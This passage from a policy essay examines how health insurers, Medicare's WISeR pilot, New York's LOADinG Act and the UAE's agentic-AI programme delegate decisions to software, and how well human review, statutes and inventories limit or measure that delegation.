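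PxDx was rule-based software that checked claims against a list, and Cigna had adopted it more than a decade earlier. Nothing in the published account suggests that it learned from data or read medical records, so the case is evidence about human sign-off and only indirectly about AI. The problem is probably larger with AI, though. Cigna used PxDx for routine tests that cost a few hundred dollars, which suit code matching. A language model can also read the records and write a plausible reason for each refusal, so an insurer could extend batch signing to claims that a list cannot sort.

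The history of PxDx partly supports the reviewer-time argument, because the limited time of doctors did hold down the number of refusals. An ordinary refusal went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna paid many small claims without looking at them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the process, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors.

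In an internal presentation from 2014, Cigna officials considered adding to the list a test of the nervous system that the company was then covering in every case without review. They estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had cost $200 to process in the ordinary way, the total would have been about $3.6 million and the change would have lost money. Batch signing made the change profitable, and Cigna added the test.

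These claims also show one reason delegation is hard to measure. When software makes processing inexpensive, it can create new decisions as well as take over existing ones. Doctors had never reviewed these claims, so a count of the reviews that software took over from doctors would have missed them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal determines who pays for care the patient has already received. Its point about faster payment has some force, because the published figures include 300,000 denials but not the number of approvals, so the denial rate can't be calculated. But Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the figures, and speeding up approvals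 would not explain why doctors spent so little time on refusals.

Appeals give some protection, as they did for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. But Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and the other 285,000 would stand without further review.

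Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Anyone with the scorecards could have divided the doctors' working hours by the totals to see how brief the reviews had become. But Cigna kept the scorecards internal and used them to track productivity. After a reporter described the process, Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law.

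The courts have not settled whether PxDx was lawful. Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed, with permission to amend, six plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* adds that the judge accepted Cigna's argument that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Patients may not be able to tell whether their claims went through a process like PxDx, which makes it hard for them to challenge it.

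By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and both sides were still questioning witnesses. Their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed with the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for class-action status. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

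### California's SB 1120

California has since written the doctor's role into law more firmly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) covers AI, algorithms and "other software tool[s]" that health plans use to judge whether care is medically necessary, so it covers a rule-based process like PxDx. Such a tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances.

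Specifying what the reviewer must consider is better than requiring a signature, because it sets an implicit minimum for the review time t. Nobody can consider a clinical history in 1.2 seconds, and a regulator could use the time logs to argue that. The statute also requires refusals sent to doctors to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. A medical director who signs 60,000 refusals a month could get a great many calls, which is a crude constraint on volume.

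For health plans, however, the statute sets maximum decision times but no minimum review time. Plans normally have five business days from receiving the necessary information, or 72 hours if the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. These deadlines protect patients from delay, but they also put pressure on the time spent on each review. If requests double and the number of reviewers stays the same, a plan can meet its deadlines by halving that time. The regulator can fine a plan for breaching either requirement, but a late decision is much easier to prove than a hasty one.

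The law also does not require health plans to publish how many decisions their tools recommend or how many hours their clinicians spend on those decisions. Plans must disclose in written policies, which the public can request, how they use and oversee the tools, and must periodically review the tools' "performance, use, and outcomes". State officials can inspect the tools and must discuss compliance in their regular survey reports. An inspector could probably gather the figures needed to measure how much work plans delegate to the tools overall, but the law does not require anyone to do so.

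California's rules are also much tighter on refusals than on approvals. The explicit ban on decisions by software covers denying, delaying and modifying care, but not approving it. The law's next sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. That could include approvals, but the sentence refers back to a provision about denials and modifications. If it doesn't include approvals, a plan could let AI approve any number of requests on its own.

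### Medicare's WISeR model

The federal government has adopted this asymmetry openly. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies review requests for more than a dozen procedures that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. Doctors can ask for approval in advance. If they don't, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

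CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets the companies use AI to affirm a request, which means finding that Medicare will probably pay. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every non-affirmation. This requirement makes sense as protection for patients, who lose more from a wrongful refusal than from a wrongful approval. But it is a weak limit on how much work is delegated to AI, because it does not apply to affirmations.

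The difference could be large. CMS cites a pilot in which Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, an insurer, used an AI tool to process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. Suppose a WISeR company's software affirmed 88% of 100,000 requests. Clinicians would have to review the other 12,000, which at ten minutes each would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Reviewing all 100,000 would take ten people. Software that could affirm more requests would leave clinicians even fewer to review, and the company would still comply fully.

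CMS's description of the review process requires a clinician for non-affirmations but doesn't say how long the clinician must spend on each one. The companies have a financial reason to keep that time short, because they receive a percentage of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for, and clinicians' time costs them money. Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Newsweek, November 2026) that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and that poor quality scores reduce its pay. Doctors can also resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. These checks don't catch a hasty refusal that nobody contests.

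WISeR provides for better data collection than SB 1120. CMS may require the companies to report figures including the numbers of affirmations and non-affirmations, the time taken to reach a decision, and how often a company reverses itself. However, time to a decision includes days in a queue, so it is a poor measure of a clinician's attention. A request could wait two days and then get ten seconds of a clinician's time. The two totals also wouldn't show how many affirmations came from software alone, unless CMS asked for that too.

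These figures go to the agency, and outsiders have struggled to get them. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, which reviews requests in Oklahoma, told Think Global Health that CMS tracks the overall volume of claims under review and the rate of non-affirmation. Olsen (2026) reported in *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* that Democratic lawmakers were still writing to CMS for more data in June 2026. About 1,000 pages of records came out in September because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for them. Writing for the EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) concluded that the programme had caused widespread delays and denials, and cited reports of harm to patients.

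The records describe a backlog, but they do not show that a shortage of clinicians to review requests held the programme back. CMS says the companies should answer within 72 hours, and the EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. In February, according to Hanson, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter. The letters in the records mostly describe faulty administration. Ohio's online portal opened late, and the Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all, which it blamed on technical problems that left clinical review unaffected. CMS demanded corrections and threatened to withhold pay, which put the companies under pressure to go faster.

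It isn't clear how much of the work AI does. An anonymous engineer told Think Global Health that the companies' AI performs much like the text-analysis software insurers have used for decades, and that CMS employees make the final decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. Both accounts could be partly true if CMS staff formally decide but nearly always follow the companies' recommendations. It would help if CMS published how often its staff depart from them.

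As with PxDx, much of the reviewing under WISeR is new, because traditional Medicare had required advance approval for only a short list of services. WISeR gives these new reviews to the companies from the start.

### Reviewers who defer, and Green's alternative

Even if a regulator fixed t at ten minutes and enforced it, reviewers might still approve what the software recommends, because automation bias does not disappear when people have time. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 45%. These radiologists looked at the evidence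 themselves, which Cigna's doctors did not do, according to the former employees.

A broader body of experiments suggests that adding a person to an AI system often fails to improve its decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. Overall, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell on decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person, but rose on creative tasks and when the AI was not better.

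The comparison does not establish Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI 90% and the two together 85%, the pair does worse than the AI alone but much better than the person alone. Some of the loss may come from people overriding good advice rather than deferring to the AI. Whatever the cause, the finding is a problem for a duty to review, because as software improves, reviewers' interventions may add less and managers will have better grounds to question paying for ten minutes of review.

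Ben Green draws a more radical conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume, without evidence, that people can do it. If they can't, the requirement does harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, and avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. The reviewer takes the blame for failing at a job that the agency had no reason to think anyone could do. The same criticism applies to Article 14 of the AI Act, which does not require proof that being aware of automation bias helps.

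Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. It would then have to let the public examine the justification and get a democratic body to approve it. For WISeR, CMS would have needed evidence before January 2026 that clinicians who see a machine's recommendation catch its wrongful refusals. US law already partly requires something like Green's second stage, since the Government Accountability Office also found that CMS should have submitted the document launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect.

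Green's proposal would cause delays, which harm people if the algorithm is better than the process it replaces. Elected bodies may also approve bad systems for bad reasons. The proposal concerns government, so it would not have applied to Cigna. Still, it would have elected bodies decide whether a function should use an algorithm at all, a decision individual reviewers have no power to make.

Requiring approval before AI is adopted would not by itself track later growth in its use, and would limit that growth only if the approval set a maximum share for AI or expired after a few years. CMS has said that it may add companies, regions and services to WISeR. Congress's control of funding is a form of renewable approval, and in June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to bar federal money from the programme. The bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution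 to repeal WISeR. The stopgap law that left the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

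## New York State: a ban on transferring public employees' duties to AI

New York State has a broader limit than California, which reserves medical refusals for clinicians but lets insurers hand much of their other work to software. Since July 2025, New York law has forbidden state agencies to use AI to take over their employees' duties, even if the AI is accurate and somebody checks every output. In February 2026, the state extended the ban to counties, cities, towns and villages.

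The ban comes from the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act (LOADinG Act), which legislators have rewritten three times. The original act also required human review of automated decisions that affect the public, but legislators removed that requirement before it took effect.

### Two safeguards in one act

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in June 2023. For a year it dealt only with how agencies should govern automated systems, according to *New York's LOADinG Act*, a history by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes the law. An amendment added the job protections on 3 June 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December as chapter 674 of the Laws of 2024.

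This first version, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), would have barred agencies from using an automated system for public benefits, or for anything else with a material impact on people's rights, safety or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers would have had to understand the system's risks and limitations, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify any decision it recommended or made. Agencies would also have had to assess each system for bias and other risks before using it and at least every two years afterwards, and to stop using any system that produced discriminatory results.

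The act also protected the agencies' own staff, who could not lose their posts, wages, benefits or non-overtime hours because of automated systems. It prohibited the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to such a system, as well as the "transfer of future duties and functions ordinarily performed by employees". If the state had created a new benefit, for example, an agency could not have let software decide who qualified, even though nobody had done that job before.

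The review duty and the transfer ban would have worked well together, because the review duty governs how an agency uses an AI system while the ban limits how much of its staff's work the agency can transfer to it.

### Three rounds of amendments

New York's governor often signs a bill after agreeing privately with legislative leaders that they will soon pass another bill to change it. Hochul signed the first of these follow-up laws, chapter 96 of 2025, on 14 February 2025, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The New York State Assembly's text of chapter 96 removes the review duty, the impact assessments and the bar on transferring future duties. It keeps the displacement and transfer clauses but moves them from the technology law to the Civil Service Law, which governs public employment.

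Chapter 96 also narrowed the range of software the ban covers. The original act included systems that apply "predefined rules". Chapter 96 limits the ban to AI systems whose predictions, recommendations or decisions may "directly impact the public", and excludes "basic automation, or pre-recorded rule-based conditional logic response systems". Software like Cigna's PxDx, which compared each claim with a list, would probably be excluded. An agency could therefore automate an employee's entire job with if-then rules and still comply with the ban.

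Legislators tried to undo much of this in June 2025. According to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025), their new bill passed the Senate by 59 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 143 to 2, and Hochul signed it in December as chapter 711. The New York State Senate (2025) text restored impact assessments and applied them to every government body in the state. It also extended the ban to automated decision-making tools, so rule-based software would have been covered again. The bill only partly restored human review. Agencies seeking to use a tool with human review had to complete an assessment, but no clause expressly required that review.

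The assessments were due to start in December 2026, but chapter 86 repealed them in February 2026, along with what remained of the review duty. The New York State Senate's text of chapter 86 also removes automated decision-making tools from the ban and extends it to local government employees. It corrects a drafting error in chapter 711, which had copied the transfer clause into the education law without changing the named employer, so the clause for school districts protected the duties of state employees. Chapter 86 names the school districts instead.

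| Law | Signed | Human review | Duties the ban protects | Software the ban covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapter 674 of 2024 | December 2024 | A condition of use | Existing and future duties of state employees | Automated decision-making systems, including rule-based ones |
| Chapter 96 of 2025 | February 2025 | None | Existing duties of state employees | AI systems, but not rule-based ones |
| Chapter 711 of 2025 | December 2025 | Part of impact assessments | Existing duties, with clauses for schools and universities | AI systems and automated decision-making tools |
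| Chapter 86 of 2026 | February 2026 | None | Existing duties, now including most local government | AI systems, but not rule-based ones |

The statutes confirm the Manhattan Institute's point that neither version of the review duty ever bound an agency. They only partly support its claim that each of the last two laws broadened the job protections. The ban came to cover more employers, but chapter 86 narrowed the range of software it covers.

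The negotiations left little public record, so it isn't clear why the review duty in particular was removed. In the memorandum for chapter 96, the sponsor called some of the original provisions unnecessarily burdensome. Gonzalez blames Hochul for weakening the transparency rules, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026).

The ban for state and local employees expires on 1 July 2028 unless legislators renew it. The Manhattan Institute gives the same date for public universities, but the law is less clear about them. The clauses covering universities are now in chapter 86, which sets no separate expiry date and says only that they take effect "in the same manner" as chapter 711. For state employees, the ban will have lasted three years, which is short compared with a handover of work to AI that could take decades.

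### Jobs and human influence

The displacement clause protects jobs, while the transfer clause applies even if nobody loses a job or any pay. An agency that let AI decide benefit claims and moved its caseworkers to other work at the same salary would satisfy the displacement clause but break the transfer clause.

In the invented benefits agency, staff handle 95% of claims unaided in year one. Drafting those claims is a duty that employees currently perform, so the transfer clause should stop AI from taking it over and keep AI's share close to 5%. The clause would apply without anyone having to show that a draft was wrong or that a claimant had suffered. Caseworkers would also keep deciding ordinary claims, so the agency could still manage without the AI. The clause is therefore a real limit on delegation by the two tests for oversight arrangements.

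The people who campaigned for the law talked mainly about jobs. In 2024, an officer of the Public Employees Federation (PEF), a union of state professionals, told lawmakers, "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems," according to the Empire Center, an Albany think tank that opposes the law. PEF (2026) reports that its president, Wayne Spence, told a conference that "AI must not come at the price of union jobs". A leaflet from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), which represents many local government workers, is headed *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

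Unions also raise concerns about how AI affects the public. NYSUT (2025), the state teachers' union, argued that governments already use AI to determine eligibility for benefits, often without oversight or the user's knowledge, and that human judgement should take precedence in decisions that could alter someone's life. It also said that the February 2025 amendment required human review of automated systems, but the amendment had abolished that requirement. In an article by Walker for PEF's publication, a member, Ford, was comfortable with chatbots managing call-centre queues but saw great risk in using AI for unemployment insurance, social work and parole decisions.

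The review duty would have addressed Ford's concern about human influence more directly than the ban does. Under the ban, a caseworker can keep her job, title and formal duties while approving AI recommendations she has barely read. The original act required review by a trained person with the power to change the result. New York's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) has an administrative policy that calls for human oversight, but the Manhattan Institute reports that in April 2025 the state comptroller found no process for checking whether agencies followed it.

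The law's definition of AI makes the ban more relevant to human influence than the campaign suggests. A system counts as AI only if it could control, materially affect or "meaningfully influence" activities that bear on the public's safety, welfare or rights. The statute's examples include policing, child welfare and eligibility for benefits. The ban therefore concentrates on work that matters to people outside the government. But it may not cover budget analysis and policy advice, because these affect any particular person only indirectly. If AI took over that work, officials could lose much of their influence over policy even if they still decided every benefit claim.

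### How work could still pass to AI

Legislators deleted the ban on transferring future duties, so new work is the easiest to give to AI. An agency that starts a new benefit can probably have AI decide claims from the first day, because no employee currently decides them. A union could reply that deciding benefit claims in general is an existing duty, but the deletion weakens that argument.

The ban is harder to apply when existing work grows. If claims double, an agency might give the additional ones to AI while staff decide as many as before. This may or may not transfer a duty, depending on whether "duty" means a type of work or the amount that employees now do, and the statute doesn't define the word.

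Something like this may already have happened in county government. New York Focus found that at least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots, which helped them manage a rise in calls after eligibility rules changed for programmes such as food assistance. If staff answer as many calls as before, a county can say it has transferred nothing, even though the chatbots' share of calls has risen from zero.

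The most disputed case is an agency that leaves posts empty as people retire and gives their work to AI, so that nobody is dismissed. The Manhattan Institute thinks the transfer clause forbids this, because the clause protects the work and not only the worker. That is the more natural reading while colleagues still do the same job, but the argument weakens when the last of them leaves. The clause protects duties "currently performed by employees", and an agency could argue that nobody currently performs a duty whose post has been empty for two years. If "currently" refers to the date of the law, the duty would still be protected, but somebody would need a record of what employees were doing on that date.

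Suppose an agency's staff decide all 1,000,000 of its claims, and the three changes happen one after another.

| Change | All claims | Staff decide | AI decides | AI's share | Does the ban allow it? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0% | – |
| A new benefit brings 1,000,000 claims | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% | Probably |
| Claims for the old benefit double | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 67% | Unclear |
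| Half the staff retire | 3,000,000 | 500,000 | 2,500,000 | 83% | Doubtful |

AI's share of the claims reaches two-thirds before any employee decides fewer claims. If the retirements also prove lawful, its share reaches 83% without anyone being dismissed.

Retirements can greatly change a workforce over time. The Empire Center reports that New York had about 43,400 state employees in office and clerical roles in 1988 and about 14,700 in 2023. The number fell by two-thirds, but the average decline was only about 3% a year, which could have come from ordinary departures alone.

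Work could also pass to AI while employees formally keep their duties. In April 2026, with the ban in force, Hochul announced AI training for more than 100,000 state employees. The state also offered AI Pro, an assistant that runs on Google's Gemini, to the 50 or more agencies that ITS supports. The announcement appears in NYPPL's *Artificial Intelligence education and training now available* (2026), a post on a blog about public employment law. In the pilot, some 1,200 users entered more than 170,000 prompts, about 140 each, for tasks that included writing policy briefs and summarizing long reports. An official who asks AI Pro for a brief is still responsible for it, even if the official changes little and AI has therefore written most of it.

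The clause also appears not to protect work that an agency has already outsourced to contractors, because it covers duties that public employees perform. The original review duty did cover "any entity acting on behalf of" an agency.

### The objection that the ban blocks better services

The Manhattan Institute argues that AI could process claims faster and reduce backlogs, but that the law prevents "almost any productivity improvements" from AI. In its view, public employees would benefit while everyone else would face higher taxes and slower services. This is a serious objection for someone waiting on an unemployment claim. The transfer clause has no exception for a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

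However, the think tank's evidence is mostly about AI helping people do their own jobs, which New York's statute doesn't prohibit. The statute bans transferring employees' duties to AI. The think tank cites an AI assistant that raised the productivity of more than 5,000 customer-support agents by 14% on average, an experiment in which generative AI cut the time professionals spent on routine writing by about 40%, and a trial in which British civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day with AI's help.

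The institute also cites an estimate by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, that 84% of the roughly 143 million complex but repetitive transactions the UK central government handles each year are highly automatable. A ban like New York's could prevent agencies from getting large benefits from AI in this kind of work, because they gain most by handing it over completely.

The Empire Center supports this objection with examples of past automation. New York employed more than 4,600 senior stenographers in 1988, and few people would want the state to have kept them all. In the past decade, public authorities replaced about 2,000 toll collectors with automated tolling, which the think tank credits with improving air quality, safety and travel times. These examples apply better to the original act than to the present one, because word processors are hardly AI systems under the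 current definition, and a toll tag that triggers a charge looks like the rule-based automation that definition excludes.

Terms such as "displacement" have no definition and no court has interpreted them, so the Manhattan Institute expects managers to avoid any use of AI that might lead to a complaint, even if the ban is narrower than its critics suggest. It predicts that agencies will keep AI away from casework and use it only for peripheral tasks. The rollout of AI Pro is consistent with that prediction, since summaries and briefs are mostly peripheral to casework.

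The state's list of AI systems suggests that agencies read the legal definition of AI more narrowly than the institute expects. The ban and the list use the same definition, and under a broad reading agencies should have reported a great many systems. In the first round, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any.

### Complaints and rulings so far

The Manhattan Institute found no formal dispute under the act when it searched court decisions, public administrative records and rulings of the Public Employment Relations Board, which hears disputes between New York's public employers and unions. The institute notes that disputes may still exist, because complaints and grievances usually become public only once they are decided, often a year or more after filing.

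The closest case is in Nassau County, on Long Island, where CSEA filed a charge with the board against the district attorney's office in September 2025. The office had introduced an automated system to enter case information. Union members had usually done this work at night for overtime pay, Newsday reported. The union objected that the office had made the change without negotiating. The LOADinG Act did not yet cover counties, so the union relied on bargaining law and its contract.

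The Manhattan Institute says a similar charge could now also proceed under the statute, but that may be too confident. The displacement clause protects only "non-overtime work", so lost overtime would not count. The union would have to use the transfer clause and show that the software is an AI system under the law. According to Long Island Press (2025), the reported developer sells both AI and robotic process automation, which usually means software that repeats a fixed sequence of steps. If the Nassau system is robotic process automation, the exclusion for rule-based software could defeat the claim. Even if the system does use AI, the union would need to show that entering case data meaningfully influences something that affects the public.

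### What government inventories count

Enforcing the transfer clause depends on knowing which duties AI has taken over. Chapter 96 requires ITS to publish an annual inventory of state AI systems. In April 2025 the comptroller found "no inventory of what AI the state is using", according to an audit summary reprinted by NYPPL (2025).

The first inventory, published on 30 December 2025, lists 19 systems, ranging from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. ITS did not validate the entries independently, and its director, Dru Rai, acknowledged that the number seemed low. New York Focus found several omissions, including the county chatbots and facial recognition that the Department of Motor Vehicles has used since 2010. The state police do not appear in the inventory. Some agencies may have withheld systems for security or privacy reasons, and the inventory leaves out purely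 internal tools.

The shared definition also gives agencies a reason to report fewer systems. An agency that lists a system in effect concedes that it is AI under the law, which would help a union challenge it under the transfer clause. There is no evidence that this explains the omissions, and unclear guidance alone may account for them.

Even a complete list of AI systems would not measure how much work agencies have delegated to them. NY Open Data's *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025) gives each system's agency, vendor, product, main capability, purpose and use, but not how many cases the system handles or how many employees handle without it. A chatbot would have one entry whether it answered 1% or 90% of a county's calls.

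The original act came closer to covering this. It required agencies to give the legislature a one-time description of the "human decision-making and discretion supported or replaced" by each system. Chapter 711 contained the same requirement. According to the Manhattan Institute, the remaining disclosures, apart from the inventory, cover only tools for employment decisions such as hiring and promotion. A bill that Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in April 2026 (New York State Senate, 2026) would require public employers to give notice before they acquire or deploy AI. The notice would help unions act before duties are transferred, but it would not show how much of the work had moved to AI five years later.

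The federal inventory is much larger, but it also lacks a field for volume or for AI's share of the work, as does the EU's database of high-risk systems. It contains 3,611 uses of AI from 56 agencies in 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, sets the questions. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. Agencies report the problem the AI is meant to solve, the date it became operational, the vendor, and whether it uses personal data. For high-impact uses, they also report on testing, training, fail-safes and appeals.

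Agencies may also report a common use only once, however many offices have it. OMB's list of common uses includes "generating first drafts of documents", so an agency where ten people draft with AI can submit the same line as an agency where everyone does. The difference is large in practice, because more than three-quarters of major federal agencies said they had deployed at least one AI chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to an OMB official quoted in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

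Even the growth in the number of uses is hard to interpret. Government Executive puts the increase over 2024 at 105% and FedScoop at nearly 70%, evidently because they start from different totals for 2024. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, but told FedScoop that it had reported research projects more fully, not changed how much AI it used. The total also includes pilots, systems that agencies have not yet deployed, and retired systems (about 9% of the total). An agency might have retired a system because staff took the work back, or because it bought a better AI system.

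Inventories count systems because their purpose is to inform the public about where government uses AI and which uses need safeguards. A system has a vendor, a purpose and a responsible office, so an agency can describe it without studying the rest of the agency's work. Calculating AI's share of decisions also requires counting those made without AI, which are in the benefits office's records, not the technology office's. When New York's legislators decide in 2028 whether to renew the ban, they should have three annual inventories to consult, but none will show that share unless ITS adds a question about it. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, has set an official target for the share of work across its government that AI agents will do.

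## The United Arab Emirates: a target for the share of government run by AI agents

On 23 April 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that it would move half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. An AI agent can plan and carry out a series of actions by itself. The UAE assesses its ministers partly on how fast they adopt AI. New York State, by contrast, forbids its agencies to transfer employees' duties to AI.

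### The target and how the government judges ministers

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. He said AI models could already manage operations and "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", and that they would also evaluate results and make improvements in real time. An agent that did all this could change how a service works before any official had looked at it.

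Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president who chairs the Presidential Court, oversees the programme. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and their organisations on their speed, mastery of AI tools and ability to adopt the change. In a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, Sheikh Mohammed added "quality of implementation", so speed alone shouldn't be enough. But none of these criteria rewards a minister for concluding that staff should keep running a service themselves.

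In May the cabinet approved the services for phase one, in four categories: citizen, resident, business and general public services. Its priorities included services with many transactions. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* adds that each ministry must form a team, headed by its minister, to convert "at least 50 per cent" of services and operations. The teams set their own targets and indicators. The cabinet also approved training in agentic AI for 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, with separate programmes for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and future trainers.

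### Progress to December 2026

The government launched its first four agents in May, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. They are more modest than the April announcement suggested. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, one supports procurement teams, one helps verify data for tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff, and one manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults.

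At the same retreat, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said that early adopters would lead international rankings of governments and that the rest risked falling further behind in capability. This resembles the competitive pressure in the gradual-disempowerment argument, but Al Olama presented it as a reason to move faster.

In June the government gave 50 federal bodies 90 days each to choose, design and begin implementing an agentic service. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs and the Presidential Court then set themselves targets of 75%, as Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment* reported. Both also announced awards for staff who build effective agents. Al Gergawi, who runs the ministry, and Sheikh Mansour, who chairs the court, are the two people in charge of the programme, so other ministers could reasonably conclude that 50% is a minimum.

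By September the government had finished the first phase, a survey of its services, operations and tasks to set priorities. On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies can build and run agents, according to *محمد بن راشد* (2026), a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. The cabinet also told all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, an AI assistant that will let people request any government service in ordinary language from March 2027.

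Two days later the government named 17 companies and other partners that will supply FedAI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists further targets in the strategy. The government wants to cut the time spent on operations and strategy-making by at least half, improve the quality and accuracy of its outputs by 90%, and run at least 90% of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. The accuracy target is hard to interpret. If 90% of decisions are already correct, accuracy cannot rise by 90%, so the target may mean removing nine errors in ten.

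Seven months into a two-year programme, neither Gokulan nor Al Bayan gives a figure for how much of the government has moved to agents.

### What the 50% could measure

The wording of the target has varied. In April it covered sectors, services and operations. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* refers at one point to processes and services. In August the target covered operations, services and tasks, according to ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), and in November sectors, services and processes. Translation may explain some of the variation, but the units are very different. Health care is a sector, renewing a doctor's licence is a service, and checking the doctor's diploma is a task. None of these accounts explains which unit the government will count, or how it would add different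 units.

The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a government offers ten services and handles 1,000,000 transactions a year. Five busy services, such as renewing identity cards, each handle 190,000 transactions that take staff three minutes apiece. Five quiet services, such as assessing disability claims, each handle 10,000 transactions that take staff three hours apiece. Officials need to use judgement in 2% of the transactions in the busy services and all of those in the quiet services.

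| What the government counts | Total | AI's share if it runs the five busy services | AI's share if it runs the five quiet services |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Services | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Transactions | 1,000,000 | 95% | 5% |
| Decisions that need judgement | 69,000 | 28% | 72% |
| Staff hours before the change | 197,500 | 24% | 76% |

In both cases the government could truthfully say that AI runs half of its services. If AI runs the busy services, it handles 950,000 of the 1,000,000 transactions, but officials still make most of the decisions that need judgement and have more time for them. If it runs the quiet services, it handles 50,000 transactions, including most of the difficult decisions and three-quarters of the work from which staff learn their jobs. The second case is more worrying for human control, but counting transactions would make it look trivial.

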